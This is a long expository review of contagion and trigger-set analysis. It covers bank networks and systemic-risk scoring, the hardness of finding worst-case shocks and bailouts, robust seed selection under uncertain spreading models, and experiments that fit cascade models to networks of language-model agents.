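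### What the data on real banks show

Battiston and colleagues applied DebtRank to institutions that borrowed from the US Federal Reserve's emergency programmes in 2008–2010, which lent about $1.2 trillion. The 22 institutions that received most of the money formed a closely connected group, and at the peak of the crisis each was systemically important. Small losses spread across several institutions could have started a system-wide default. *Network models of financial systemic risk* credits the study with showing that relatively small banks can rank among the most important. But Battiston and colleagues had to estimate the links between the institutions, and their results depend on the assumption that distress spreads before default.

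Firms can also be systemically important. *Identifying systemically important companies in the entire liability network* (2018) calculated DebtRank for Austrian banks and firms together from 2008 data. Larger institutions tended to score higher, but several medium-sized banks and firms also had high scores. A search limited to banks would have missed the 55% of systemic risk that came from firms.

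Studies that count defaults find less contagion. In *Risk Assessment for Banking Systems* (2006), Elsinger, Lehar and Summer combined data on all Austrian banks with Eisenberg-Noe clearing. They simulated random changes in market prices and loan losses, and separated the banks that failed directly from these shocks from those that failed because other banks hadn't paid them. Shared exposures, which cause many banks to lose money at once, were a much larger source of risk than interbank loans. Contagion was rare but could destroy a large part of the banking system.

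In *Simulation Methods to Assess the Danger of Contagion in Interbank Markets* (2011), Upper reviewed similar studies from several countries and reached much the same conclusion, that contagious defaults seemed unlikely but could be very damaging. Upper also warned that the simulations rest on strong assumptions. Most start with a single bank's failure, so they would not detect the problem in the three-bank example. This gap is serious if shared exposures are the main danger, because shared exposures make A and B more likely to fail together.

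#### A limit on contagion through loans

Simple accounting helps explain why interbank contagion is rare in these models. Suppose bank i has outside assets e(i) and capital w(i), and owes a share β(i) of its debts to other banks. If it loses all its outside assets, its own shareholders absorb the first w(i) of the loss. Other banks bear only a share β(i) of the rest. Glasserman and Young (2015), in *How Likely Is Contagion in Financial Networks?*, proved that the banks it brings down can therefore have a combined capital of at most

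β(i) × (e(i) − w(i)).

In an illustrative system of 100 identical banks, each has outside assets of 90, interbank loans of 10 and capital of 8. Each owes 92, of which 10 is to other banks. A bank that loses all its outside assets falls 82 short of what it owes, and other banks bear 10/92 of that shortfall, or about 8.9. Because each of them has capital of 8, at most one other bank can fail as a result.

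The same accounting works for groups of identical banks, and the limits add up. For half of the 100 banks to fail, at least 24 must lose all their outside assets. Calculating this lower bound on the size of a trigger set requires only each bank's totals, not the individual loans. But the bound assumes that default destroys no value. Legal costs, hurried sales and frozen payments can make the true minimum much smaller.

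### Fire sales of assets that many banks hold

Banks can also bring each other down without lending to each other. Suppose two banks each hold 100 worth of the same bonds and have capital of 5. If one gets into trouble and has to sell quickly, pushing the price down by 6%, the other loses 6 and fails. A search based only on loans would treat these two banks as unconnected.

These fire sales can also make two failures together do more damage than the sum of their separate effects. If one bank's sales lower the price by 3% and two banks' sales lower it by 6%, a third holder with the same balance sheet survives either failure alone but not both. This works like the three-bank example, except that the losses come from a falling bond price instead of unpaid loans.

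*Systemic stress test model for shared portfolio networks* applied a model of this kind to the largest institutional holders of Greek, Irish, Italian, Portuguese and Spanish government debt during the crisis of 2010–2012. It found that the system was mostly stable before the crisis and became unstable during it. The largest holders were usually the most important, but in the unstable state some smaller holders mattered too. A list of critical banks can therefore become outdated just when regulators need it. The model's output closely matched the timeline of the crisis, but the study estimated the model's parameters from crisis data, so the match is weaker evidence than an accurate forecast would be.

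### How hard it is to find the worst shock

*Sensitivity and Computational Complexity in Financial Networks* (Hemenway and Khanna, 2015) showed that finding the worst shock can be intractable even for a regulator with complete data. In the paper's model, institutions own shares in outside assets and in one another. If an institution's value drops below a threshold, it immediately loses a further amount, for example because investors lose confidence.

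The regulator knows every holding and the maximum total value that outside assets will lose, but not which assets will fall. Finding the largest number of failures that such a loss could cause is NP-hard. Under a stronger assumption about the difficulty of logic problems, even approximating that number well is computationally infeasible.

These results hold even when the network has no loops of ownership, since the difficulty comes from the sudden extra loss at the threshold. The proof relates the problem to searching a two-sided network for a large group of nodes in which every node on one side is linked to every node on the other. This is similar to finding a few assets that many fragile institutions all hold. A stress test checks a limited number of scenarios, so in some networks it could miss one that is far worse than any it checks.

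Other research chooses banks instead of assets, which is closer to the search for trigger sets. Berman (2011), in *On the Computational Complexity of Measuring Global Stability of Banking Networks*, measures stability by what happens when a subset of banks suffers shocks at the same time. *Debt Swapping for Risk Mitigation in Financial Networks* (2021) proves that it is NP-hard to calculate how much the worst shock to k banks affects a particular bank, but tractable when k is at most a small constant.

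Because of that exception, computing power is not the main obstacle to finding small trigger sets among the world's largest banks. A computer that could clear a network's payments 1,000 times a second would check every set of five among 75 banks, about 17 million sets, in less than five hours. For 800 banks, roughly the number in Austria in 2008, it could check every set of three in about a day, but checking every set of five would take about 85 years.

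### The cheapest set of banks to rescue

The reverse problem is to choose which banks to rescue. A rescue can spread from bank to bank just as a failure can. For example, ten banks might form a ring in which each owes 10 to the next and has no assets except the 10 it is owed. They are all solvent if they all pay, but if each waits to be paid first, none of them can pay. A regulator who lends 10 to any one bank starts the payments, which travel around the ring until that bank can repay the loan.

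Jackson and Pernoud proved in *Credit Freezes, Equilibrium Multiplicity, and Optimal Bailouts in Financial Networks* (2020) that finding the smallest total injection of capital that keeps every bank solvent is NP-hard when payments don't settle at the best possible outcome. Their proof uses the partition problem, which is to decide whether a list of numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums.

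The problem remains hard even when the goal is limited. *Bailouts in Financial Networks* (2021) proved that saving as many banks as possible on a fixed budget is NP-hard. It also used an argument based on finding dense groups of nodes to show that the problem is hard to approximate if defaults are costly. *Optimal Bailouts and Strategic Debt Forgiveness in Financial Networks* (2022) found that when default costs are high enough, it is NP-hard to calculate even the smallest budget that saves one given bank.

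The problem may be easier in real networks. *Optimal Bailouts in Diversified Financial Networks* (2024) shows that a simple bailout rule based on each firm's characteristics and position is optimal for a wide range of random networks, including those with a densely connected core and a sparser periphery, a pattern researchers have found in several financial systems. Elsinger and colleagues found that preventing contagion in Austria would have taken surprisingly little money.

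The banks to rescue may differ from the ones that start the cascade. In the three-bank example with no recovery, saving A costs 6, but giving C just 2 lets it survive both defaults.

### Official lists score one bank at a time

Regulators don't search for trigger sets when they decide which banks are critical to the world economy. They use a method set by the Basel Committee, an international group of banking supervisors. The Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks* bases each bank's score on 13 indicators in five categories, each worth 20%:

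- size
- activity across borders
- links with other financial institutions
- how hard it would be to replace the bank's services, such as payments
- complexity

The sample includes the 75 largest banks in the world. A bank's score on each indicator is its share of the sample total, multiplied by 10,000, so a bank with 3% of the sample's total exposures scores 300 for size. The overall score is the average of the five category scores, with the score for hard-to-replace services capped. Banks that score above 130 points go on the list, and supervisors can add others.

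The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulation between countries, publishes a list of systemically important banks each November. Banks on the list fall into buckets by score, and those in higher buckets must hold more capital. According to the FSB's *2025 list of global systemically important banks* (2025), all listed banks also face closer supervision and must plan for how authorities could wind them down.

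The latest list came out on 25 November 2026. Yicai Global's *FSB Keeps China’s Five Large State-Owned Banks in Same Buckets* (2026) reports that it has 29 banks, as in the previous year:

| Bucket | Number of banks | Change from 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | – |
| 4 | 1 (JPMorgan Chase) | – |
| 3 | 5 | BNP Paribas moved up from bucket 2 |
| 2 | 7 | – |
| 1 | 16 | Mitsubishi UFJ moved down from bucket 2 |

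BNP Paribas (2026) says that its new bucket requires an extra capital buffer of 2% of risk-weighted assets from January 2028.

The score measures how much damage a bank's failure would do, not how likely the bank is to fail. It does this reasonably well, since larger and more connected banks tend to be more systemically important. The Basel Committee also argues that indicators are more robust than the available models. This is reasonable, given how much trigger sets change with assumptions about recovery and losses before default.

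But individual bank scores can't identify dangerous combinations. Adding the scores for each pair of banks would always rank the two highest-scoring banks first, whether or not they threaten the same lenders. A search over groups would use the actual loans and shared holdings to test every small set of banks, then list the minimal trigger sets. Regulators could use that list alongside the scores and check which sets appear under several assumptions about recovery.

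In October 2026, the Basel Committee (2026) finalised measures against window-dressing, in which banks reduce their activity around reporting dates to lower their scores, and opened a consultation on the scoring method. A proposed change would raise the size at which banks must publish their indicators from €200 billion to €350 billion. Walker (2026) reports in *Basel G-Sib rule change could spare 24 banks reporting* that this would cut the additional group of reporting banks by 60%, which would leave outside researchers with less data.

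### Reconstructing hidden exposures

The public indicators show how much a bank has lent to and borrowed from other financial institutions in total, but not which ones. Central banks sometimes have records of individual loans, but they rarely release them in full. For example, *Elimination of systemic risk in financial networks* (2014) used data on about 800 Austrian banks from 2006 to 2008, which the central bank had anonymised and rescaled.

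Researchers who have only the totals often assume that each bank spreads its lending as evenly as the totals allow, an approach known as maximum entropy. This assumption can change the trigger sets completely. In the 50 copies of the three-bank example, each of the 100 borrowers owes 6 and each of the 50 lenders has lent 12. Under the even spread, every lender has lent 0.12 to every borrower. All the totals are the same, so the Basel indicators for interbank lending and borrowing would be too.

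With no recovery, the number of borrowers that must default is very different in the two networks:

| Outcome | Actual loans | Loans spread evenly |
|---|---|---|
| At least one lender fails | 2 | 84 |
| All 50 lenders fail | 100 | 84 |

The even spread hides all the dangerous pairs, but it also makes a collapse of the whole system look easier than it is. Mistrulli (2011) compared maximum entropy estimates with actual loans between Italian banks and found that the method usually underestimated contagion, but could overestimate it depending on the structure of the network, recovery rates and banks' capital.

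Hemenway and Khanna showed that a small error in the data on one shareholding can lead to a much larger error in an institution's market value, but only where institutions own shares in one another in loops. Their formula allows the error to grow about tenfold if outside investors own only 5% of each institution.

A more cautious approach is to generate many networks that match the known totals and run the search on each one. Gandy and Veraart (2017) take this approach to estimate each bank's probability of default. A regulator could record how often each trigger set causes a collapse across these networks. Even a pair that causes a collapse in only a few networks may be worth investigating, because the regulator can ask the two banks who their lenders are.

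## How trigger sets change when the spreading model is uncertain

Analysts rarely know the exact probability that one agent's failure will spread to another, or even whether one failed neighbour is enough to make an agent fail. When they change such an assumption and repeat a search, it may find a different trigger set, the original set may do more or less damage, or both.

Suppose a network consists of 20 separate stars, each with a central agent linked to 100 others, and each link transmits a failure with probability 10%. Any ten centres cause 110 failures on average, counting themselves. A tiny change in the estimated probabilities can make a search for the ten most damaging seeds pick ten different centres, although the old ones are almost as damaging. If every link's probability is really 5%, the most damaging sets stay the same but cause only 60 failures on average. Similarly, a change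 in the assumed recovery rate can make a dangerous pair of banks harmless.

### How errors in link probabilities change a cascade

He and Kempe (2015), in *Stability of Influence Maximization*, showed that fairly small errors in estimated link probabilities can matter a great deal. Their example has two separate groups of n agents, with every agent linked to all the others in its group. The estimated probability on every link is 1/n, so each failure causes about one more on average. A cascade from one seed soon dies out if the true probability is somewhat lower, but can reach a large share of the group if it is somewhat higher. When the true probabilities are low in one group and high in the other, a seed in the first causes very few further failures, but no algorithm can identify the better group from the estimates because they are the same for both.

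They also calculated the expected number of failures from one seed in a single group of 200:

| Error in every link probability | All true values at the low end | All true values at the high end |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.2 | 15.1 |
| 20% | 4.3 | 24.0 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 66.5 |

To test whether a network is unstable in this way, He and Kempe give each link an interval that contains its true probability. They then look for the seed set of size k whose expected spread could differ most from the prediction. If this largest difference is small, the predictions are reliable for every set of that size. A large difference warns that the chosen seeds may be wrong, but they could do half the predicted damage and still be the best available.

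This maximum is very hard to compute. The 2014 version of the paper claimed that the difference was submodular, which would have given a greedy search a guarantee. The 2015 version withdraws the claim, after other researchers found a counterexample, and proves that no efficient algorithm can come within a factor n^(1−ε) of the maximum unless every NP problem has an efficient randomized algorithm.

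He and Kempe searched for the largest differences in spread that errors in the model could cause, using a method that isn't guaranteed to find them. They tested several artificial networks, a co-authorship network of 1,768 computer scientists and a network of retweets about the Haiti earthquake. With errors of 10% or less, the differences were fairly small, though the search may have missed larger ones. With errors of 20% or more, they were large enough to overwhelm the predicted spread. He and Kempe consider errors above 20% quite common in social network data.

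Independent random errors in link probabilities do much less harm than errors that many links share. If a link's true probability is equally likely to be 8% or 12%, independently of the other links, cascades have exactly the same distribution as if it were 10%. A shared error might arise if a whole department under-reports how often its members ask each other for advice.

### Choosing seeds for the worst case

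Two 2016 papers, both called *Robust Influence Maximization*, look for seed sets that do well whichever spreading model is correct. They compare a set's spread under each possible model with the best possible spread under that model, and score the set by its worst result across the models.

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2016), in *Robust Influence Maximization*, assume that each link's probability lies in a known interval. If θ is one possible assignment of probabilities and S*(θ) is the best set of k seeds under it, the score of a set S is

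g(S) = min over θ of σ(S; θ) / σ(S*(θ); θ).

In the star example, suppose each link's probability is between 5% and 10%. In the worst case, the ten chosen centres have 5% links and the other ten have 10% links, so the score is 60/110, or about 55%, and no other set of ten scores higher.

Their algorithm runs the greedy method twice, first with every probability at the bottom of its interval and then with every probability at the top. It keeps whichever set spreads further under the lowest probabilities. Let α be that set's spread under the lowest probabilities divided by the spread of the second run's set under the highest. The score is then at least (1 − 1/e)α, a bound the user can calculate once the algorithm has chosen the seeds. The usual limit of 1 − 1/e on what an efficient algorithm can guarantee still applies, and in some networks no set scores well. With two groups like He and Kempe's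 and a single seed, the best score is of order (log n)/n, even when the intervals are only about as wide as the tiny probabilities.

Chen and colleagues tested 50 seeds on data from Flixster, a film-rating site, where earlier researchers had estimated each link's probability from 318 observations on average. By Chen and colleagues' formula, a link that transmitted in 10% of 318 observations could have a true probability anywhere from about 3% to 32%. In two versions of the network, α was only about 0.04 and 0.08, and the true scores were at most about 0.12 and 0.20.

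These scores are very pessimistic because they allow nearly all the links the chosen seeds rely on to be weak while the rest are strong. Still, the experiment shows how much data a worst-case guarantee needs. In one version, raising α to 0.8 took about 77,000 observations per link when every link was sampled equally, and about 33,000 when the sampling followed cascades from the current best seeds. Sampling only the seeds' own links left α stuck at 0.12, because the links further along the cascade remained uncertain.

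*Robust Influence Maximization* (He and Kempe, 2016) starts instead from a list of M candidate models, such as networks estimated from different topics or months. The score is the worst ratio across all M models. Unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm limited to fewer than about k ln M seeds can guarantee a score within a factor n^(1−ε) of the best.

With more seeds, a good guarantee becomes possible. The algorithm picks a target ratio c and adds up a set's ratios under all the models, counting none of them as more than c, so a high ratio under one model can't make up for a low ratio under another. It adds seeds greedily until the ratio under every model is close to c, then tries a higher or lower c. With (1 + ln M + ln(3/γ))k seeds, it achieves at least 1 − 1/e times the best score possible with k seeds, minus γ. For M = 5 models and γ = 0.1, that means about six times as many seeds.

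Far fewer seeds were enough in real networks. Xinran He and David Kempe built five Twitter networks from tweets on different topics, and six networks of news sites and blogs from different months. With 50% more than k seeds, their robust algorithm and two simpler ones did at least as well under every model as the greedy method did with k seeds chosen for that model alone. The networks evidently shared most of their influential members. The robust algorithm was clearly better than the simpler ones only under extreme uncertainty, when the transmission probabilities could be anywhere from zero to twice their estimates.

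They also tried the independent cascade model, its continuous-time version and the linear threshold model on one network of 500 users, and again found seeds that did well under all three. All three models have diminishing returns, which both 2016 guarantees depend on. The test therefore doesn't show whether such seeds exist when agents fail only after several neighbours have.

Later work has extended worst-case planning to other kinds of influence. *Robust Intervention in Networks* (2025) plans for the worst case when the influence network itself is uncertain. *Robust Opinion Maximization* (2026) models people who adjust their opinions towards their neighbours'. It gives a way to choose whose stubbornness to change when people's private opinions are uncertain, and handles networks of a million people in minutes. Its fastest method doesn't cover correlated errors, which are probably the ones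 that matter most.

### Seeds spread apart or placed together

Changing the number of exposures an agent needs to fail can reverse which placement of seeds is best. For example, suppose ten agents form two groups of five, with a link between every pair of agents in the same group and no links between the groups. The table shows how many agents have failed by the end.

| Seeds | One failed neighbour is enough | Two failed neighbours are needed |
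|---|---|---|
| One in each group | 10 | 2 |
| Two in the same group | 5 | 5 |
| Two in one group, one in the other | 10 | 6 |

Seeds should be in different groups under simple contagion, because a second seed in the same group causes no additional failures. Under complex contagion, however, seeds in different groups cause no failures beyond their own. If a cascade counts as system-wide once five agents have failed, the minimal trigger sets are the ten single agents under simple contagion and the 20 pairs within a group under complex contagion.

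Someone who doesn't know which rule applies and scores pairs by their worst ratio should put both seeds in the same group. That pair achieves at least 50% of the best two-seed result under either rule, compared with 40% for the separated pair. A third seed removes this trade-off, since the three-seed set in the last row does at least as well as the best pair under each rule.

*Think Globally, Act Locally* (2020) proves a similar result for large random networks with communities nested inside larger ones. When each agent needs the same number of active neighbours (at least two) to activate, the best plan is to put all the seeds in one community.

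In real populations, some agents may adopt a behaviour after one exposure while others need more. *Diffusion of complex contagions is shaped by a trade-off* (2024) describes a trade-off between reach and reinforcement. In a large random network with few seeds, almost no one is linked to two of them, so whether the behaviour keeps spreading depends on how often a single exposure is enough, how many neighbours each person has and how long people stay influential.

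### When a few more random seeds are enough

Choosing seeds carefully may not be worth the trouble under simple contagion. Akbarpour, Malladi and Saberi (2018), in *Just a Few Seeds More*, explain why with a star of n people around one central person, where each informed person informs each neighbour with probability 1/2. Seeding the centre informs about n/2 people. A random seed is almost certainly not the centre, but has an even chance of informing it. With x random seeds, the expected number is about

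(n/2)(1 − (1/2)^x),

which is 97% of the best result for five seeds. Hubs are easy to reach through their neighbours because they have so many of them.

Akbarpour and colleagues proved a general result for random networks, and the published version of their paper (2025) reaches the same conclusion. Suppose people have d links on average and each link transmits with probability c. If cd is above 1, random seeding needs only a few more seeds to match the best possible choice, even one made with advance knowledge of who will talk to whom. The number of extra seeds may grow with the network, but as slowly as one likes. If cd is 1 or less, even the best seeds reach a share of the population that shrinks toward zero as the network grows.

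In simulations with 1,000 people and cd = 1.5, seven random seeds reached at least 95% as many people as the best five. In such a network, a single random seed starts a large cascade about 58% of the time, and five random seeds do so about 99% of the time. Almost any five agents therefore form a trigger set, so an attacker gains little from a map of the network.

The argument holds only if one exposure is enough, contact is frequent enough, and there is enough time. In data from Indian villages, random seeding needed up to about 15 extra seeds to match central seeds when only the first one or two rounds counted, but fewer than nine from the third round on. Choosing seeds carefully therefore matters more if operators can stop a cascade early. *Seeding with Costly Network Information* (2019) adds that the result is an average over random networks and covers only large cascades, so a particular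 network can be an exception. For simple contagion, Sadler's *Seeding a Simple Contagion* (2025) proposes a compromise that needs only rough data. It sorts people into broad categories, estimates how many new infections a seed from each category causes, and seeds the best category.

The argument fails under complex contagion because random seeds rarely share a neighbour. Suppose there are 50 separate groups of five instead of two, and an agent fails only after two of its neighbours have failed. A well-chosen pair always brings down a group, but ten random seeds have only about a 54% chance of including two agents from the same group. Akbarpour and colleagues accept that random seeding does badly under threshold rules, although they expect their result to hold if enough people need only one exposure.

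### Field trials of chosen seeds

Beaman, BenYishay and colleagues (2021), in *Can Network Theory-Based Targeting Increase Technology Adoption?*, tested seed placement in 200 villages in Malawi. Government advisers trained two farmers in each village in pit planting, a way of growing maize in shallow pits that hold water. In 50 villages, the advisers chose the two farmers as usual. In the other 150, the researchers chose the pair that spread the technique furthest in simulations. The simulations assumed simple contagion in 50 of these villages, complex contagion in another 50, and complex contagion on a network guessed from where people lived in the last 50.

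The main outcome was whether any farmer other than the seeds adopted the technique. This happened in 42% of the advisers' villages by the second year and 54% by the third. The table shows the difference from those villages in percentage points, with standard errors in brackets. The third-year data cover 141 villages.

| Rule for choosing the pair | Second year | Third year |
|---|---|---|
| Complex contagion | +25 (9) | +30 (10) |
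| Simple contagion | +16 (10) | +19 (11) |
| Complex contagion, guessed network | +11 (10) | +19 (11) |

This is good evidence that the choice of seeds mattered, but weak evidence that pairs chosen for complex contagion beat pairs chosen for simple contagion. If the two rules were equally good, a gap this large would arise by chance about a quarter of the time (p = 0.30 and 0.24). Adoption also remained low. In the third year it was about 11% in the villages with pairs chosen for complex contagion and 7.5% in the advisers' villages, a difference that wasn't statistically significant.

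The pairs chosen for complex contagion were also more central, so the trial doesn't isolate the effect of placing seeds together. Beaman and colleagues acknowledge other possible explanations, but point to two further results. Simulations of simple contagion predicted some adoption in 85% of the advisers' villages by the second year, twice the actual figure. After a year, farmers with links to both trained seeds were also 6.2 percentage points more likely to know how to pit plant than farmers with no such links, while those with one link were 1.7 points more likely (p = 0.07 for the difference). For adoption in the second year, the figures were 3.9 and 1.2 points (p = 0.16).

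Lee, Lazer and Riedl (2025) ran a cleaner test by varying the number of exposures directly. In a country-scale marketing experiment, they encouraged either one or two of a person's friends to share a coupon for mobile data.

Mapping whole villages is expensive, and villagers may already know who spreads news well, so Banerjee and colleagues asked villagers in India. *Using Gossips to Spread Information* (2014) compares villages where the seeds were people named as good gossips, village elders or random residents. Each village had either three or five seeds, with the number also chosen at random. The researchers used the number of phone calls they received as the outcome. Random seeds sometimes included a gossip, so the analysis also estimates the effect of reaching at least one gossip. Beaman and colleagues cite later work by Banerjee and colleagues on immunization in India as evidence that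 information spreads faster from central people.

*Clinical trial of an AI-augmented intervention for HIV prevention* (2020) enrolled 713 young people experiencing homelessness in a large US city. One arm had peer leaders chosen by an algorithm, another had the young people with the most social links as leaders, and the third had no intervention. Key risk behaviours fell significantly only in the algorithm arm. This favours the algorithm, but a significant change in one arm and not in another doesn't by itself establish a difference between them. The trial measured behaviour, not the path of a cascade, so it can't show which spreading rule was at work.

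### Searching when a missed set is the main danger

A marketer or health agency needs one seed set that works reasonably well whichever model is correct, but a defender needs to know about every set that could be dangerous under any plausible model. The robust methods discard many of these sets. In the example with two groups of five, the worst-case score favours two seeds in the same group, but if one exposure is enough, only a pair with one seed in each group brings down all ten agents.

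When link probabilities are uncertain, a defender can first search for trigger sets with every probability at the maximum of its interval. Raising a probability never makes a cascade smaller in the independent cascade model, so any set that is a trigger set for some values within the intervals is also one at the maximums. The defender can then retest the sets found with every probability at its minimum. Those that still start a system-wide cascade are dangerous whatever the true values are, and the rest depend on the uncertain links. With intervals as wide as Flixster's, the first search could return too many sets to use. The defender could then collect more data on the links that cascades from those sets pass through, as Chen and colleagues did.

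This shortcut doesn't work for power grids, where an extra failure can make a blackout smaller, or when the candidate rules are of different kinds. It is safer to search under each rule separately and combine the lists. At least one search should test groups of agents that share neighbours, because tests of single agents can miss them. Each candidate set also needs a simulation, because the seeds' own links aren't enough to predict the full spread. *Emergent Directedness in Social Contagion* (2025) cites a proof that this prediction is NP-hard for complex contagions. For language-model agents, none of the standard rules may predict the spread well, so it is worth including runs of the real system.

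Sets that are nearly or equally as damaging as the worst one also matter more to a defender. The 20 stars contain 184,756 equally damaging sets of ten centres, and a search that returns only one of them misses half the dangerous agents. Repeating the search while excluding earlier answers would soon find the other agents.

Tests of search methods should reflect this difference. *Causal Influence Maximization with Steady-State Guarantees* (2026) describes a useful stress test that adds noise to the data or strengthens the spread by up to 20%, then measures how far the chosen seeds fall short of the best. A method could pass this test by finding one excellent set and missing many others, so a defender should instead plant known trigger sets in a simulated network, change the spreading rule, and count how many of them the search misses.

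## Experiments testing cascade models on language-model agents

In the classical models, an agent responds only to its neighbours, through a threshold or a fixed probability per link. Researchers who study people usually have to infer that response from records of who did what. With a language-model agent, they can measure it by describing a situation in a prompt and asking the same question hundreds of times. Several experiments from 2026 measure responses this way or fit cascade models to groups of agents, and their results support some parts of the classical models much better than others.

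### How one agent responds to its contacts

The most direct test is in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (Baumann and Starnini, 2026), which simulated networks of 1,000 agents, all running on mistral:7b, a small open-weight model. The prompt told each agent to act as a social media user who tries to maximize engagement. It showed the agent a post, gave the number of followed accounts that supported it, and asked whether the agent would share it, yes or no. The simulation chose the seeds at random and asked an agent again each time another of its contacts shared the post. Agents had no memory of earlier answers and never withdrew a post.

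Baumann and Starnini used four posts. Two called for migration to be limited or stopped, one called for defunding the police, and one supported everybody's right to own a gun. For each post, they measured f(m,k), the probability that an agent shares the post when asked once, given that m of its k contacts have shared it. They asked 200 times for each combination of m and k, with k up to 155, which took about two million queries per post.

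An agent shared at most 1% of the time when 2 of its 10 contacts were active, and between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post, when 20 of 100 were. This doesn't fit a rule based on the fraction of active contacts, under which the two cases would have the same effect. A rule based on a fixed number of contacts doesn't fit either. The table shows the point at which sharing became more likely than not, across the four posts.

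| Contacts | Fraction that must have shared | Number that must have shared |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 28–34% | about 6–7 |
| 50 | 18–29% | about 9–15 |
| 152 | 8–12% | about 12–18 |

A post's content mattered most for agents with few contacts. When one of an agent's three contacts had shared a post, the agent shared it 82% of the time if it was the gun post, 23% if it was the police post, and 2% if it was the post about stopping migration. So the same model on the same network can produce something close to a simple contagion for one message and a complex contagion for another.

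### From single responses to whole cascades

An agent that ends up with m sharing contacts has had several chances to share, one at each count from 1 to m. It stays inactive only if it declined every time. Because the agents have no memory, the refusals are independent, and the probability that the agent has shared by then is

F(m,k) = 1 − (1 − f(1,k)) (1 − f(2,k)) … (1 − f(m,k)).

If an agent shares with probability 10%, 20% and 50% when one, two and three of its contacts have shared, F is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 64%. F never falls as m rises, even though f dips slightly in places for agents with many contacts. Baumann and Starnini also show that the agent behaves exactly as if it had drawn a random threshold once, from a distribution that depends on k, and shared when it reached that threshold. These agents therefore follow a threshold model, but one more general than the fixed-threshold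 or linear threshold model.

Using F in an existing theory of cascades on random networks, Baumann and Starnini calculated how many random seeds it takes before half the agents share:

| Post | Random network, 2 contacts on average | Random network, 5 contacts on average | Network with hubs, about 6 on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit migration | 214 | 102 | 61 |
| Stop migration | more than 300 | 211 | 133 |
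| Defund the police | 187 | 135 | 99 |
| Right to own a gun | 16 | 58 | 44 |

The full simulations, which called the model for every decision, closely matched these predictions, except that the police post spread slightly earlier. This agreement is unsurprising, since the agents could respond only to the post and the two numbers. The result shows that the measurement captured what these agents respond to, but agents with memory or richer instructions may also respond to many other things.

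The seeds were random, so the numbers in the table are also not the sizes of minimum trigger sets. Far fewer seeds could probably start the same cascades if they were placed close together.

#### Whether greedy selection keeps its guarantee

The measurements imply that Mossel and Roch's theorem doesn't apply to these agents. The theorem gives greedy selection its 63% guarantee if each additional active neighbour adds less to an agent's chance of activating than the one before. For an agent with ten contacts, f is at most 1% when two are sharing, so the first two raise F to at most about 2%. When all ten are sharing, f and F are both close to one. The other eight contacts therefore add about 12 percentage points each on average, compared with at most about one point each for the first two.

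Greedy selection may still find good seeds on many such networks, but without a guarantee. CELF's shortcut is also unsafe here, because it assumes that a seed's gain never rises as more seeds are added. The gun post on a sparse network is a partial exception, because when an agent has only two or three contacts, the first one to share has most of the influence.

### Errors from ignoring the number of contacts

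Many tests of language-model agents put every agent in the same position, such as one large group where each agent sees all the others. To find out what such tests miss, Baumann and Starnini gave every agent the same response curve, which averaged the curves measured for each number of contacts in the network. The predicted share of agents reached was off by an average of 14 percentage points across the twelve combinations of post and network. On the network with hubs, the error ranged from 15 to 36 points.

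The averaged curve usually overestimated the chance that an agent would share. In the network with hubs, 71% of agents have three to five contacts, but the few agents with ten or more account for 94% of the average because they cover so many different values of k. For the gun post on the sparsest network, the curve underestimated the chance of sharing when one in three contacts had shared, giving 45% instead of 82%, so it failed to predict a cascade that reached most of the network.

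A curve measured in one large group did even worse. It predicted that five random seeds would tip every network when applied as a fraction, and that no post would spread much beyond its seeds when applied as a count. There seems to be no simple correction, because errors on the same network differed by a factor of about two between posts whose responses depended on the number of contacts to a similar degree.

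When the measurement covers the right range of contacts, a searcher can replace each model call with a random draw from f(m,k), so testing seed sets in a black-box search takes almost no compute. For agents with at most 20 contacts, measuring every combination of m and k with 200 queries each takes 42,000 queries per post, perhaps as many as a few dozen full simulations would use.

### An independent-cascade model of false claims

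Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, studied groups of agents that work together on a task and reuse one another's output. They model the spread of one false claim. Let s(i,t) be the probability that agent i has adopted the claim at round t, β the transmission rate and δ the recovery rate, which covers forgetting and correction. Then

s(i,t+1) = (1 − δ) s(i,t) + (1 − s(i,t)) [1 − Π (1 − β s(j,t))],

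where the product runs over the agents j whose messages agent i reads. The bracket is the independent cascade formula, the chance that at least one neighbour succeeds. Unlike in the standard model, a neighbour gets a new chance every round, and agents can recover.

While the claim is still rare, every s is small. The bracket is then close to β times the sum of the neighbours' probabilities, and the factor 1 − s(i,t) is close to 1, so

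s(i,t+1) ≈ (1 − δ) s(i,t) + β Σ s(j,t).

How fast this grows depends on the network's spectral radius ρ, the largest eigenvalue of the table that records who reads whom. It measures how quickly the number of routes a message can take multiplies with each extra step. If five agents all read one another, every route can continue in four ways, so ρ is 4. If a hub exchanges messages with four workers, routes continue in four ways from the hub but only one way from a worker, and ρ is the geometric mean, 2. In each round the claim's prevalence grows by a factor of about 1 − δ + βρ, so it increases when

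βρ > δ.

Xie and colleagues fitted β and δ by giving one of five agents a random codeword and counting how many agents repeated it over five rounds. They ran 20 trials for each layout. The layouts determine the values of ρ here.

| Layout | ρ | β | δ | Agents reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hub and four workers | 2 | 0.67 | 0 | 100% |
| One-way chain | 0 | 0.92 | 0.005 | 92% |
| All read all | 4 | 0.37 | 0.025 | 98% |

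A fourth layout, a chain with some links running backwards, gave β = 0.85. The model fits the observed curves closely, but it has two adjustable parameters and each layout has only four points. Xie and colleagues mainly compared it with a close variant of the same formula, so the results don't show that an independent-cascade rule fits better than a threshold rule. Repeating a codeword is also much easier than accepting a claim.

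A more serious problem for the classical picture is that the fitted β ranges from 0.37 to 0.92. The independent cascade model treats β as a property of a link, so it should stay the same when the links around it change. It plausibly varies because an agent reading four messages gives each one less weight. Baumann and Starnini's data show a similar effect. Agents shared the post about limiting migration 41% of the time when one of two contacts shared it, but only 20% of the time when one of three did. Layout doesn't explain all the variation in β, however. When Xie and colleagues fitted the model to false claims in realistic tasks, two frameworks that both use a hub gave β = 0.22 and 0.47.

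The growth condition also fails for the chain. A one-way chain has no loops, so its spectral radius ρ is 0 and the condition predicts no growth, yet the codeword reached 92% of the agents. The condition describes growth over many rounds in a network with loops, while a message needs only four steps to travel the length of this short chain. For small workflows without loops, following the links from each possible seed is more informative than calculating the spectral radius.

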